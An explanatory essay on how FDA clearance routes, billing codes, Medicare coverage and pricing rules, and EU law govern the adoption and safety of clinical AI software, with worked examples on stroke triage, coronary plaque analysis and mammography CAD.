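# How payment and reimbursement rules govern the safety of deployed AI

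## What do payment rules decide that safety law does not?

Insurers, government programmes and national health services are payers, meaning they pay hospitals and doctors for care on a patient's behalf. Payment and reimbursement rules determine which services they pay for, for which patients, and how much. Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and draft clinical notes, and somebody has to pay for that software. The largest single payer in the United States is Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it.

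The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers safety law for medical devices, which include many kinds of clinical software. It decides whether a company may sell a device, but its decisions do not bind CMS on payment. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, call the safety and payment systems "decoupled" and argue that this lets AI raise the cost of care without necessarily improving it.

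A hypothetical company has written software that analyses CT angiograms, which are scans of the blood vessels in the brain, and alerts the stroke team when it detects a probable clot in a large artery. Treatment works better the sooner it starts, so a faster alert could spare a patient some disability. Before a claim for using the software is paid, someone must decide whether the company may sell it, whether its use has a billing code, whether a payer will cover that use, and how much the payer will pay.

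### May the company sell it?

FDA answers this question through three main routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show independently that the device is safe and effective. A low- to moderate-risk device with no predecessor on the market goes through "De Novo" classification. If a predecessor exists, the company can use the 510(k) route, named for a section of the statute, and show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the 510(k) standard as comparative, but adds that safety and effectiveness still underlie each review and that the average submission now exceeds 1,000 pages.

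The stroke tool has a predecessor, ContaCT, which does much the same job. Viz.ai asked FDA to classify ContaCT in September 2017, and FDA created a device class for it in February 2018. Later products can use the 510(k) route, but they must also meet the "special controls" in FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The company has to describe its algorithms, set its test protocols in advance and show that the software provides effective triage, for instance by getting a specialist to look at an urgent scan sooner. The test data must include enough cases from important patient groups and types of scanner to estimate performance for each. The label must set out who the tool is for, which scanners it works with and when it may fail.

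All of these controls concern labelling and testing before sale. None requires the company to measure the software's accuracy once hospitals are using it. The class is also meant for software with a modest role, which does not mark a spot on the image or remove any scan from the reading queue, while ordinary care continues alongside it.

Of the 1,430 AI devices that FDA authorised up to the end of 2025, 1,376 (96.2%) came through the 510(k) route, according to Lee and Youn (2026) in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 devices on a slightly earlier list to a registered trial. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or ability to function. The search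 relied on trial links in FDA's own summaries and on automated queries of a publication database, so it probably missed some studies, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the finding that such trials are rare.

After a device is sold, FDA's requirements are mostly reactive. The AI company Harrison.ai listed the continuing duties in a press release, *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access to innovative radiology AI*. They are quality management, complaint handling, adverse event reports, recalls, audits and registration. Several of these start only when somebody notices a fault. If the stroke software misses a clot and a radiologist finds it half an hour later during the normal reading, the hospital may never record a device problem. FDA says that recalls affect fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices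 in which 6% had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. These figures do not conflict, because the first is annual and the second cumulative, but both leave out errors that nobody reported.

### Does its use have a billing code?

A billing code is the standard number a hospital or doctor uses to claim payment for a service. A panel convened by the American Medical Association decides what goes into Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the US code set for doctors' services and most outpatient tests. The panel gives emerging services a temporary Category III code, used mainly to collect data, and established services a permanent Category I code.

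CMS sets a payment after the panel has created a code. For software that measures plaque in the coronary arteries, the panel created a Category I code in September 2024 and CMS proposed a payment for it in July 2025, according to the coding organisation AAPC. Few AI products get a Category I code. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*, radiology had only one for newer AI at the time, for software that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries, and plaque analysis was about to become the second. Many applications have no billable code, as AHRA's *AI in Radiology Coding Compliance and the Road Ahead* notes, so a hospital cannot report them as a separate service, however useful they are.

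Accounts differ on how much evidence a code requires. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the CPT route does not rely on a standard of clinical effectiveness. Radiology Business credits strong clinical data with getting the two coronary tools their codes. Both may be right. Good studies evidently help an application, but that doesn't mean every tool must show a fixed amount of benefit.

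*AI in Radiology*, a survey of the situation in 2025 by the billing company Ventra Health, found no dedicated CPT code for stroke triage software. Hospitals record the software's use on inpatient claims with a code from a different system, ICD-10-PCS, but that code does not trigger payment by itself.

### Will a payer cover it?

A coverage decision determines whether a payer will pay for a service, and for which patients. The Social Security Act bars Medicare from paying for items and services that are not "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury. Congress did not define the phrase. CMS sometimes decides for the whole country whether a service meets this standard, but more often the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims decide. They pay many claims without a written policy on the service. Under their manual, a service meets the standard if it is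 safe and effective, not experimental, and appropriate for the patient.

Medicare's test overlaps only partly with FDA's. FDA compares the stroke software with earlier stroke software, for the use on its label. A Medicare contractor has to consider whether a service is appropriate for the patient who received it, who is typically over 65. Software could match its predecessor in every respect and still be unnecessary for a patient whose clot the doctors had already found. A device normally needs clearance before Medicare will pay for it, but clearance does not oblige Medicare to pay. At this stage, payers in many other countries commission a health technology assessment, a formal review of benefits, harms and costs.

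Private insurers make their own coverage decisions, but Abramoff, Dai and Zou (2024) observe in *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI* that they are often quick to follow CMS on medical AI. (Abramoff is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, an AI company.) Ventra Health found no separate contractor policy on the stroke tool. Medicare covers the emergency admission, including the software as part of the care.

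### How much will the payer pay?

That depends first on the type of payment. Under fee-for-service, the payer pays for each visit, test or procedure. If the stroke software had its own code and price, the hospital would earn something every time the software ran, so it would have a reason to buy the software and to run it even on patients who hardly need it.

A bundled payment is one fixed sum for a whole hospital stay or procedure. Medicare pays for most inpatient care this way, sorting each stay into a diagnosis-related group and paying the price set for that group. The hospital then has to pay for the stroke software out of the fixed sum. It can recover that cost only indirectly, if the software shortens stays, saves staff time or brings in patients who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

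Capitation is a fixed sum per patient per period, whatever services the patient uses. A medical group paid this way gains if the software prevents a disability that the group would have had to pay for in later years, and loses if the software only adds expense. Abramoff and colleagues consider the financial effect of AI relatively easy to model under full capitation, but only a small number of American providers are paid that way.

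How well the software performs does not enter into any of these arrangements directly. CMS did look at clinical evidence, however, when it made an exception to the bundle for ContaCT. In September 2020 it granted the product a New Technology Add-on Payment, an extra sum on top of the price of the stay. ACR's *CMS' New Technology Add-On Payment Ruling*, from the American College of Radiology, describes this as the first such payment to an AI software company and gives the maximum as $1,040 per use. Viz.ai had to meet criteria of newness, cost and clinical improvement, and for the last it showed that ContaCT reduced the time to treatment, as Health Imaging's *How CMS Grants New Technology Add-On Payments and Determines Substantial Similarity* recounts. An approved add-on runs for three years, after which CMS assumes that the price of the stay has absorbed the cost. Navathe's complaint to Penn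 LDI is that nobody at CMS weighs the clinical improvement against the cost, and that a requirement of high cost may encourage developers to charge more. (The formulas themselves are a subject of their own.)

The hypothetical company arrives too late for most of this. Its software resembles ContaCT, which helps with FDA because the 510(k) route requires similarity to an earlier device. That similarity would hurt an ordinary application for the add-on, because CMS does not treat a technology as new if it is substantially similar to an existing one. So in late 2026 the company would probably have a lawful product with no CPT code and no extra payment. Medicare would pay the hospital a fixed price for the stroke admission, and the hospital would cover the software's licence fee out of that.

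### Conditions that payers attach

A payer can require more than a valid code and a medical need, and it can attach the requirement to a single claim or to the whole hospital. A condition of payment must be met before the payer owes anything for a particular claim. For example, Medicare pays for nursing care at home only if a doctor or another authorised practitioner certifies that the patient needs it. To take part in Medicare, a hospital must also meet conditions of participation, such as running an infection control programme. A hospital that fails one and does not correct the fault can lose its Medicare agreement and all of its Medicare revenue.

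For the stroke tool, a condition of payment might require the hospital to have checked the software's alerts against the final diagnoses in the past quarter before it can receive the add-on. That works only while Medicare pays an add-on. Once the price of the stay covers the software, Medicare would have to refuse payment for the whole admission to enforce the condition, which is hard to imagine for an emergency stroke. A condition of participation could still apply, for instance by requiring every hospital in Medicare to monitor the clinical AI it uses, whether or not it bills for the AI. But the penalty for violating such a condition is so severe that CMS rarely imposes it.

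### Hidden regulation

Payers' decisions on codes, coverage and price can shape the use of AI about as firmly as a legal rule. Hidden regulation here means a payment rule that changes which AI systems hospitals adopt, or how they use them, by making some uses profitable and others unaffordable. The use itself stays lawful whatever the payer decides. A refusal of coverage can qualify, since the patient remains free to pay. Jain and colleagues mention AI readings of mammograms that some patients pay for themselves.

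The ContaCT add-on fits the definition. American hospitals could lawfully buy the software from early 2018, but no rule required them to. The add-on took effect on 1 October 2020. Vizient, a purchasing organisation for hospitals, later found that use had grown rapidly among its members, with the number of procedures more than doubling. It attributed the growth to the CMS decision, according to AuntMinnie's *Report reimbursement drives adoption of AI software for stroke*. Stroke centres were also expanding their clot removal services in those years, so some of the growth would surely have happened anyway. It is clear enough how the add-on would increase use, but not how much of the growth it caused.

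In April 2026, FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software, stroke triage among them, from 510(k) review if manufacturers met certain conditions, including a plan for monitoring after sale. The refusal costs developers money and will affect which products reach hospitals, but it is ordinary regulation rather than a payment rule, because a company may not sell the software without clearance. This regulation seems to catch real problems. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey reports FDA's statement that, over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared for one class of image-reading software, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that FDA also cited the limits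 of monitoring after sale.

Liability insurance covers the legal costs of a hospital or manufacturer after a tool harms somebody, whereas payment rules determine whether using the tool earns anything.

### The room that safety law leaves at the end of 2026

How much payment rules matter for AI safety depends partly on how much safety law already covers. In the United States, safety law has recently come to cover less. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, and in January 2026 the FDA reissued its interpretation of this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and give enough of the basis for its recommendation that the professional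 does not rely primarily on the software.

In their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find the new version considerably more permissive than the 2022 one. FDA used to treat software as a device if it produced a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a disease. It now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion" over software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, and it lists several risk scores as examples of software it will leave alone. FDA is choosing not to regulate these products without conceding that they are exempt, so it could change its mind. One example is a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need review if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The line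 between those cases is unclear, and the two lawyers ask whether FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

The stroke tool is still a device because it analyses images. A related product that estimated a patient's long-term risk of stroke from the medical record could plausibly be sold without FDA review. The safety of such software depends more on the hospital's own checks and the payer's terms.

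In the European Union, the gap is in when safety duties take effect. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

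Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026. In the meantime, the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies and has its own duties after sale. *AI Act AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), by the certification company DQS, describes that regulation as the only route to market for AI-enabled medical devices as of March 2026. A German or French hospital can therefore buy certified stroke software today, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will not bind the manufacturer before August 2028.

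## How does Medicare set a price for AI software?

Medicare publishes most of its prices in advance, in fee schedules that CMS revises every year. It has separate schedules for doctors' services, hospital outpatient services and inpatient stays, so it may pay different amounts for the same software, or nothing, depending on where the patient was treated. CMS built all three schedules around things that hospitals and clinics use up, such as staff time, equipment and supplies. AI software fits this badly because it is expensive to develop but costs very little to run on one more patient, and hospitals usually license it for a yearly subscription or a fee for each use.

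### Physician fees

The Physician Fee Schedule pays for doctors' services in any setting and, when a test takes place in a doctor's own office, for the cost of providing it. For each service CMS sets three numbers, called relative value units. Work units stand for the doctor's time, skill and effort, practice expense units for staff, equipment, supplies and overheads, and malpractice units for liability insurance. CMS adjusts each number for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

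Fee = [(work × local work index) + (practice expense × local expense index) + (malpractice × local malpractice index)] × conversion factor

For 2026 the conversion factor is $33.40 for most doctors and $33.57 for those who take part in certain alternative payment models, according to *CMS Finalizes CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*. In an area with average costs, a hypothetical test with 1.00 work unit, 2.00 practice expense units and 0.05 malpractice units would pay 3.05 × $33.40, or $101.87.

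Suppose the test needs software for which the vendor charges $950 a scan. To recover that fee, the practice would need about 28 more units, over nine times as many as the whole test has, and they don't fit naturally into any of the three categories. Work units are for the doctor's effort, which the software may reduce. Malpractice units are based on insurance premiums. CMS calculates the remaining category, practice expense, mainly from minutes of clinical staff time, disposable supplies and minutes of equipment use. The clinic's staff don't carry out the analysis, and it uses no disposable supplies. The equipment calculation spreads a machine's purchase price over its expected life and its minutes of use each year, but software billed per scan has no purchase price.

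CMS has usually treated software as overhead, like rent. It allocates overhead largely in proportion to each service's direct costs and the doctor's work, so it allocates very little to a service that is almost entirely software.

CMS has worked around the problem one service at a time, for example by copying the price of a comparable service or letting its regional contractors set one. *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), a post on consultant Bruce Quinn's blog Discoveries in Health Policy, calls this a couple of years of "patchwork solutions".

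Medicare can also pay too much under this formula. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) points out that if AI takes over part of a doctor's task, Medicare may keep paying for labour the service no longer needs. A lower conversion factor reduces every fee in the schedule, including any that covers software, while the vendor's licence costs the same as before. This matters for 2027 because CMS's final rule cuts physician pay by more than the agency proposed in July, as *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027* (Landi, 2026) reports.

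### Hospital outpatient fees

CMS sorts outpatient services into payment groups, and the services in each group should be clinically similar and cost roughly the same. It calculates each group's weight from hospitals' past claims, after converting their charges into estimated costs. The price is the weight times a conversion factor, which Health Capital Topics' *CMS Publishes 2026 OPPS Final Rule* gives as $91.415 for 2026. The lowest of the three groups for imaging with contrast has a weight of 1.9603, so its national price is $179.20. The price for the highest group is $800.90, according to the ACR's summary of the rule.

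A service's price therefore depends partly on which other services share its group. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) reports that the payment for a stress test fell 29%, from $311.40 to $220.60, when CMS restructured the groups for diagnostic tests in 2026. The cost of performing the test is unlikely to have fallen that much in one year.

CMS "packages" many items, so the payment for the main service covers them and they have no separate price. It always packages some items, and packages others only when they appear on the same claim as certain larger services. Packaging gives hospitals a reason to economise on supplies and minor tests. If CMS packages software with a scan, the hospital receives the same amount whether or not it runs the software.

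Hospitals have not yet submitted the claims CMS would need to calculate a weight for a new service, so CMS can place the service in a temporary new technology group. Each of these groups covers a range of costs, and Medicare pays the midpoint of the range. CMS chooses the group using the information it has, often from the manufacturer, and keeps the service there until it has enough claims to choose an ordinary group.

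AI software for coronary plaque analysis, for example, measures fatty deposits in the heart's arteries from a CT scan that the patient has already had. Medicare's 2026 hospital rate for the analysis, billed under code 75577, is $950.50 before local adjustments, which is the midpoint of a payment band that runs from $901 to $1,000. The patient normally owes 20%, or $190.10, and Medicare pays the other $760.40. The hospital receives this on top of its payment for the scan. The rate for the analysis is higher than the rate for any of the three groups for imaging with contrast.

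If the vendor charged a hypothetical $900 per analysis, the hospital would keep about $50 towards its own costs each time. If CMS instead packaged the analysis with the scan, the hospital would lose $900 each time. The packaging decision can therefore determine whether a hospital can afford the software.

### Inpatient stays and the add-on

Medicare pays a fixed price for an inpatient stay that depends on the diagnosis group that applies at discharge, as *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* explains. The price is roughly a base rate multiplied by the group's weight, adjusted for local wages and certain kinds of hospital. CMS recalculates the weights each year from older claims, so the price takes a few years to reflect the cost of a new tool. Congress created the new technology add-on payment to cover that gap.

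To qualify through the standard route, a technology must meet three criteria:

- It must be new. In practice, this means it has been on the market for no more than two to three years and is not substantially similar to something older.
- It must be costly. The average charge for cases that use it has to exceed a threshold that CMS publishes for the diagnosis group.
- It must offer a substantial clinical improvement over existing options, for example by allowing an earlier diagnosis that changes treatment, or by reducing deaths or complications.

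Approval does not guarantee the hospital an extra payment for every patient. For most technologies, Medicare pays the lesser of two amounts:

Add-on = the lesser of 65% × (cost of the technology) and 65% × (cost of the stay − normal payment for the stay)

Medicare pays no add-on if the stay costs less than the normal payment. The maximum add-on for ContaCT, Viz.ai's stroke software, is $1,040, which is 65% of $1,600. The table applies that maximum to three stays with an invented normal payment of $15,000.

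| Cost of the stay | Cost above the normal payment | 65% of that excess | Add-on paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,500 | None | None | $0 |
| $15,800 | $800 | $520 | $520 |
| $18,000 | $3,000 | $1,950 | $1,040 |

The hospital gets the full add-on only when the stay costs at least $1,600 more than Medicare's standard payment. A hospital that treats strokes cheaply may never collect the add-on, even if the software is the reason its costs are low.

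The $1,600 figure is harder to determine than the cost of an implant because the cost per patient under a subscription depends on the number of patients. If a hospital pays $40,000 a year, the software costs $1,600 per stay with 25 eligible stays and $400 with 100, but the maximum add-on is $1,040 in both cases. A hospital that collected the maximum for all 100 stays would receive $104,000 for a $40,000 subscription. The formula is reasonable for a device that the hospital buys for each patient, but with a flat subscription it can overpay large hospitals and underpay small ones.

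### The end of the shortcut to an add-on

Until recently, a device with special FDA status, in most cases a "breakthrough" designation, could skip two of the three criteria. CMS treated the device as new and as a substantial clinical improvement, so the manufacturer had to show only that it was costly. CMS has now abolished this alternative route, according to the California Hospital Association's *Summary of FY 2027 IPPS LTCH Final Rule* (2026). CMS released the rule on 31 July 2026 and published it on 4 August, and the regulations took effect on 1 October (Holland & Knight, 2026).

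The main argument for abolition is that a breakthrough designation is based on expected benefit. FDA can grant it early in development, on a reasonable expectation that the device could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. The device still needed FDA's authorisation before Medicare would pay the add-on, but the manufacturer never had to show CMS that the expected improvement had occurred. Only the cost test remained, so the complaint that add-ons encourage high prices applied in full.

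Manufacturers, however, can reasonably object that collecting evidence uses up the time they have to earn the add-on. The period in which a device counts as new starts around the time it reaches the market, so a company that then spends two years collecting results from patients of Medicare age may have little of it left. Small companies will find this hardest, and some useful devices may reach hospitals later as a result.

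For AI software, the case for abolishing the shortcut around the clinical improvement criterion seems stronger than the case for keeping it. Any hospital that uses a stroke tool can produce data on treatment times within months, whereas the benefit of an implant may take years to appear. Viz.ai met the criterion in 2020 without the shortcut, using evidence that treatment was faster but not that fewer patients ended up disabled. Software can therefore qualify through the standard route, and the evidence required is not especially demanding.

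### The SaMS proposal of July 2026

By 2026 CMS had conceded that its outpatient payment groups did not suit software. In its proposed rule for 2027, it attributed this to "technologies driven by proprietary algorithms and scalable non-material costs" (quoted in Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). CMS also raised a concern about per-click fees, which can be a real cost of the service but can also work as a royalty or an inducement to use the software more, depending on the contract.

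CMS proposed a new category, Software as a Medical Service (SaMS), for software that supports clinical decisions by analysing patient data with an algorithm. The category excludes billing programs and electronic records. The new name replaces "software as a service", which already meant ordinary cloud software. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, CMS listed 36 billing codes as SaMS, including codes for software that reads retinal photographs, estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries, predicts fractures and measures brain structures on MRI. Hospitals could already bill separately for 21 of these, which CMS proposed moving from ordinary payment groups to new technology groups at about their 2026 payment rates.

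It also proposed a new status label, "O1", to mark a service as separately payable software. Each outpatient code has a status label, which determines whether Medicare pays for the service separately and whether a discount applies when the hospital performs several services together. Under O1, Medicare would pay the full price every time. CMS also asked for views on applying a discount instead, which could matter a good deal to vendors. If a hospital ran two analyses on one patient, priced at $950.50 and $750.50, it would receive $1,701 at full payment. Under the usual discount, which halves the price of every service after the most expensive one, it would receive $1,325.75.

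Some software on the list was packaged whenever the hospital billed it with a larger service, and CMS proposed no change to this. The agency had considered packaging such software in every case but decided that this could interrupt patients' access.

The most disputed part concerned commercial algorithms that analyse existing laboratory results, for instance by rereading a patient's genome or estimating from a digital image of a tissue slide whether a cancer will return. Medicare paid for these under its Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule. CMS proposed to move ten billing codes for them to the outpatient system and to send most future ones there too. A September post by Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) gives CMS's reasons. The analysis does not inherently need a certified laboratory, and the laboratory schedule's pricing methods work poorly for proprietary algorithms. Patients pay no share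 of the cost under that schedule, and it has no mechanism for offsetting new spending with cuts elsewhere. CMS also wanted to treat an algorithm the same way whether its input was a CT scan or a laboratory result.

The College of American Pathologists and the blood and biotherapies association AABB opposed the move. AABB (2026) told CMS that it could shift costs to patients and providers. AABB is right about patients, since someone who paid nothing for a $700 analysis under the laboratory schedule would owe $140 at the ordinary 20% rate, unless supplementary insurance covered it. But CMS's argument for consistency is also sound, because a patient already owes a share when an algorithm reads a CT scan.

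### What CMS adopted in November 2026

CMS issued the final outpatient rule on 3 November, with a smaller general increase than it had proposed (Muoio, 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). It announced the physician rule the next day. *CMS Pulls Algorithmic Lab Tests Off the CLFS* (2026), on Quinn's blog Discoveries in Health Policy, gives the fullest account of the software provisions. The blog credits the post to the AI model Claude.

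CMS kept the SaMS category and the O1 label with its separate payment. It also went ahead with the laboratory move and expanded it from ten codes to 14. From 1 January 2027, Medicare will treat a stand-alone algorithm that runs on existing laboratory data as an "other diagnostic test", and patients will pay the ordinary share. The 14 codes also get national prices under the physician schedule. CMS carried these over from 2026 and rounded them to fit the new technology bands, so the amounts barely change in the first year. It corrected the list after comments and dropped one code that no longer existed. The accounts of the final rule concentrate on these laboratory codes, so it is less certain that all 21 other codes moved exactly as CMS had proposed.

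CMS put off deciding what the software is worth. It has settled where future laboratory algorithms will fit in its payment system but has not explained how it will price them. In July it promised a fuller plan for the following year. In December, according to Bettelheim, officials were still working out how to value some AI services and asking industry for suggestions. A CMS roadmap from November favours paying for results, which so far happens mostly in pilot programmes.

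This is a defensible stopgap. A temporary group protects a small service from a sudden drop like the one that hit stress tests, and the label should let CMS see for the first time what it spends on clinical software. But the new prices copy the old ones, which came from a method that CMS says does not suit software, so any price that was too high in 2026 will probably still be too high in 2027.

### The industry's bill

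Device makers want a more permanent arrangement. In its response to the outpatient rule for 2025, the trade association AdvaMed asked for a formal payment route for AI devices (AdvaMed, *Final CMS Hospital Outpatient Payment Rule Contains Significant Improvement for Patient Access*). In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the Health Tech Investment Act to create one. The bill would require CMS to put "algorithm-based" services that use FDA-authorised devices into new technology groups for at least five years, at a price based on costs the manufacturer submits. CMS could then use five years of claims to set a lasting price.

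Supporters of a guaranteed period can argue that early claims data are unreliable. When only a few hospitals use a product, and some record the subscription as general overhead, the claims may make it look much cheaper than it is. CMS may then cut the price before the product can spread. Investors also dislike a price that the agency can change every November. A guaranteed period would deal with both problems, and it would help most with software that benefits patients but saves the hospital no money.

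The main problem is that the vendor can largely set the price when it is based on the hospital's cost. That cost is whatever licence fee the vendor charges, even though the vendor spends very little to analyse one more scan. Outpatient payment is also budget neutral, so CMS has to offset extra spending on software by paying slightly less for other services. Patients would also pay their 20% share. The guarantee would apply to any qualifying service with FDA authorisation, which most AI devices obtain by showing that they resemble an earlier product. Medicare would be committed to a fixed price for five years, even for software that may turn out to add nothing.

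The bill would be easier to defend if it required the manufacturer to produce evidence of benefit during those years. As introduced, it sets that time aside for finding out what the software costs.

### Performance after the hospital has bought the software

Medicare pays a hospital $950.50 for code 75577 whether the plaque measurement was accurate or badly wrong, as long as the service was medically necessary and the hospital performed it. Medicare bases the physician price on the resources a service uses and the outpatient price on its costs, so neither price would change if an update made the software less accurate.

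The add-on comes closest to testing performance because it has a clinical improvement criterion. But CMS reviews the manufacturer's evidence only once, and that evidence usually comes from other hospitals. In later years, CMS checks whether the technology still counts as new, not whether the improvement has lasted. The SaMS proposal, as Discoveries in Health Policy describes it, does not require performance reporting either. The O1 label will track how often hospitals bill for each program, but not the program's errors.

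Medicare ties some outpatient payment to quality reporting. Hospitals that met the reporting requirements received the full 2.6% increase for 2026, and the others lost two percentage points of it. One measure in the programme records whether a CT scan had an excessive radiation dose or inadequate image quality, and CMS has extended the period in which hospitals may report it voluntarily, according to ACC's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). The measure does not cover the accuracy of software that reads the scan.

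## Does payment decide which AI tools are used?

The clearest case of payment spreading a diagnostic program is computer-aided detection (CAD), which predates the current wave of AI. CAD software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, a breast X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether they need a closer look. The FDA approved the first product in 1998 after promising results on sets of test images, but by 2001 radiologists were still using CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms.

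Congress had already required Medicare to cover computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, and CMS increased the payment in 2002. In 2003 Medicare paid $19.13 on top of the mammogram fee, $15.82 for running the software and $3.31 for the radiologist's extra work, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues found in Medicare's records that the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*, a news report on their paper in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. A later analysis by Fenton's team put the share at 79.7% in 2009, according to The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*.

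Congress acted before there was evidence from ordinary clinics. According to Fenton and his colleagues, manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales and lobbied for it. Members of Congress may also have feared appearing to deny women a cancer test, and Congress no longer had its own technology assessment office to advise them.

### What CAD did for women

Two large studies used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries. The 2007 study covered 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using computer-aided detection (CAD) during those years, so the researchers could compare the same facilities before and after they adopted it.

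The 2015 study was larger and used only digital mammograms. It compared 495,818 examinations that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

| Measure | 2007 study, before CAD | 2007 study, after CAD | 2015 study, without CAD | 2015 study, with CAD |
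|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

After the seven facilities adopted CAD, false alarms rose by about 30 for every 1,000 women without cancer, and the biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram there after the change.

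The 2007 study may have underrated CAD because its radiologists were still learning to use an early product, mostly on film. The 2015 study addresses much of this concern, since its results did not change when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD. In the same study, 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it, possibly because they were less inclined to act on a visible lesion that the software had left unmarked. The researchers advised caution about this subgroup. Neither study assigned women to CAD at random, so clinics may have used it more on difficult cases. Still, a substantial benefit would be hard to miss in more than 600,000 examinations.

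Fenton's team estimated in The ASCO Post that Medicare spent about $279 million on CAD and its consequences from 2001 to 2009. About $163 million of this was the extra fee, and $54 million was for follow-up tests and biopsies. The remaining $62 million was for treating ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which in some older women would never have caused harm. The team calculated that CAD led 4,612 additional Medicare patients to have this treatment. CAD fees cost all American payers together over $400 million a year, according to the 2015 study. By then Medicare was paying roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20.

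### How the separate fee ended

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017 because nearly everybody used it, not because of these results. *CPT 2017 Radiology Code Changes* (2017), in the American Medical Association's coding newsletter, CPT Assistant, explains that the CPT panel had been looking for pairs of radiology services that doctors performed together at least 75% of the time, so that it could merge their codes. Mammography and CAD were one such pair. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) describes the merged codes as "reflecting the current standard of care".

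Clinics did lose some money. The new fee for a screening mammogram was higher than the old one, but lower than the old fee and the CAD payment combined, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*

The negative studies seem to have had little effect on clinics before that. Radiology Business reports a survey of digital mammography facilities in which 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. The researchers had expected a fall.

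### Newer software, better evidence and no fee

The newer AI programs for mammograms learn from large sets of images, and better evidence supports them. The strongest comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the Swedish standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas.

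The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard screening group. The trial aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it did, since the ratio was 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That interval is too wide to prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

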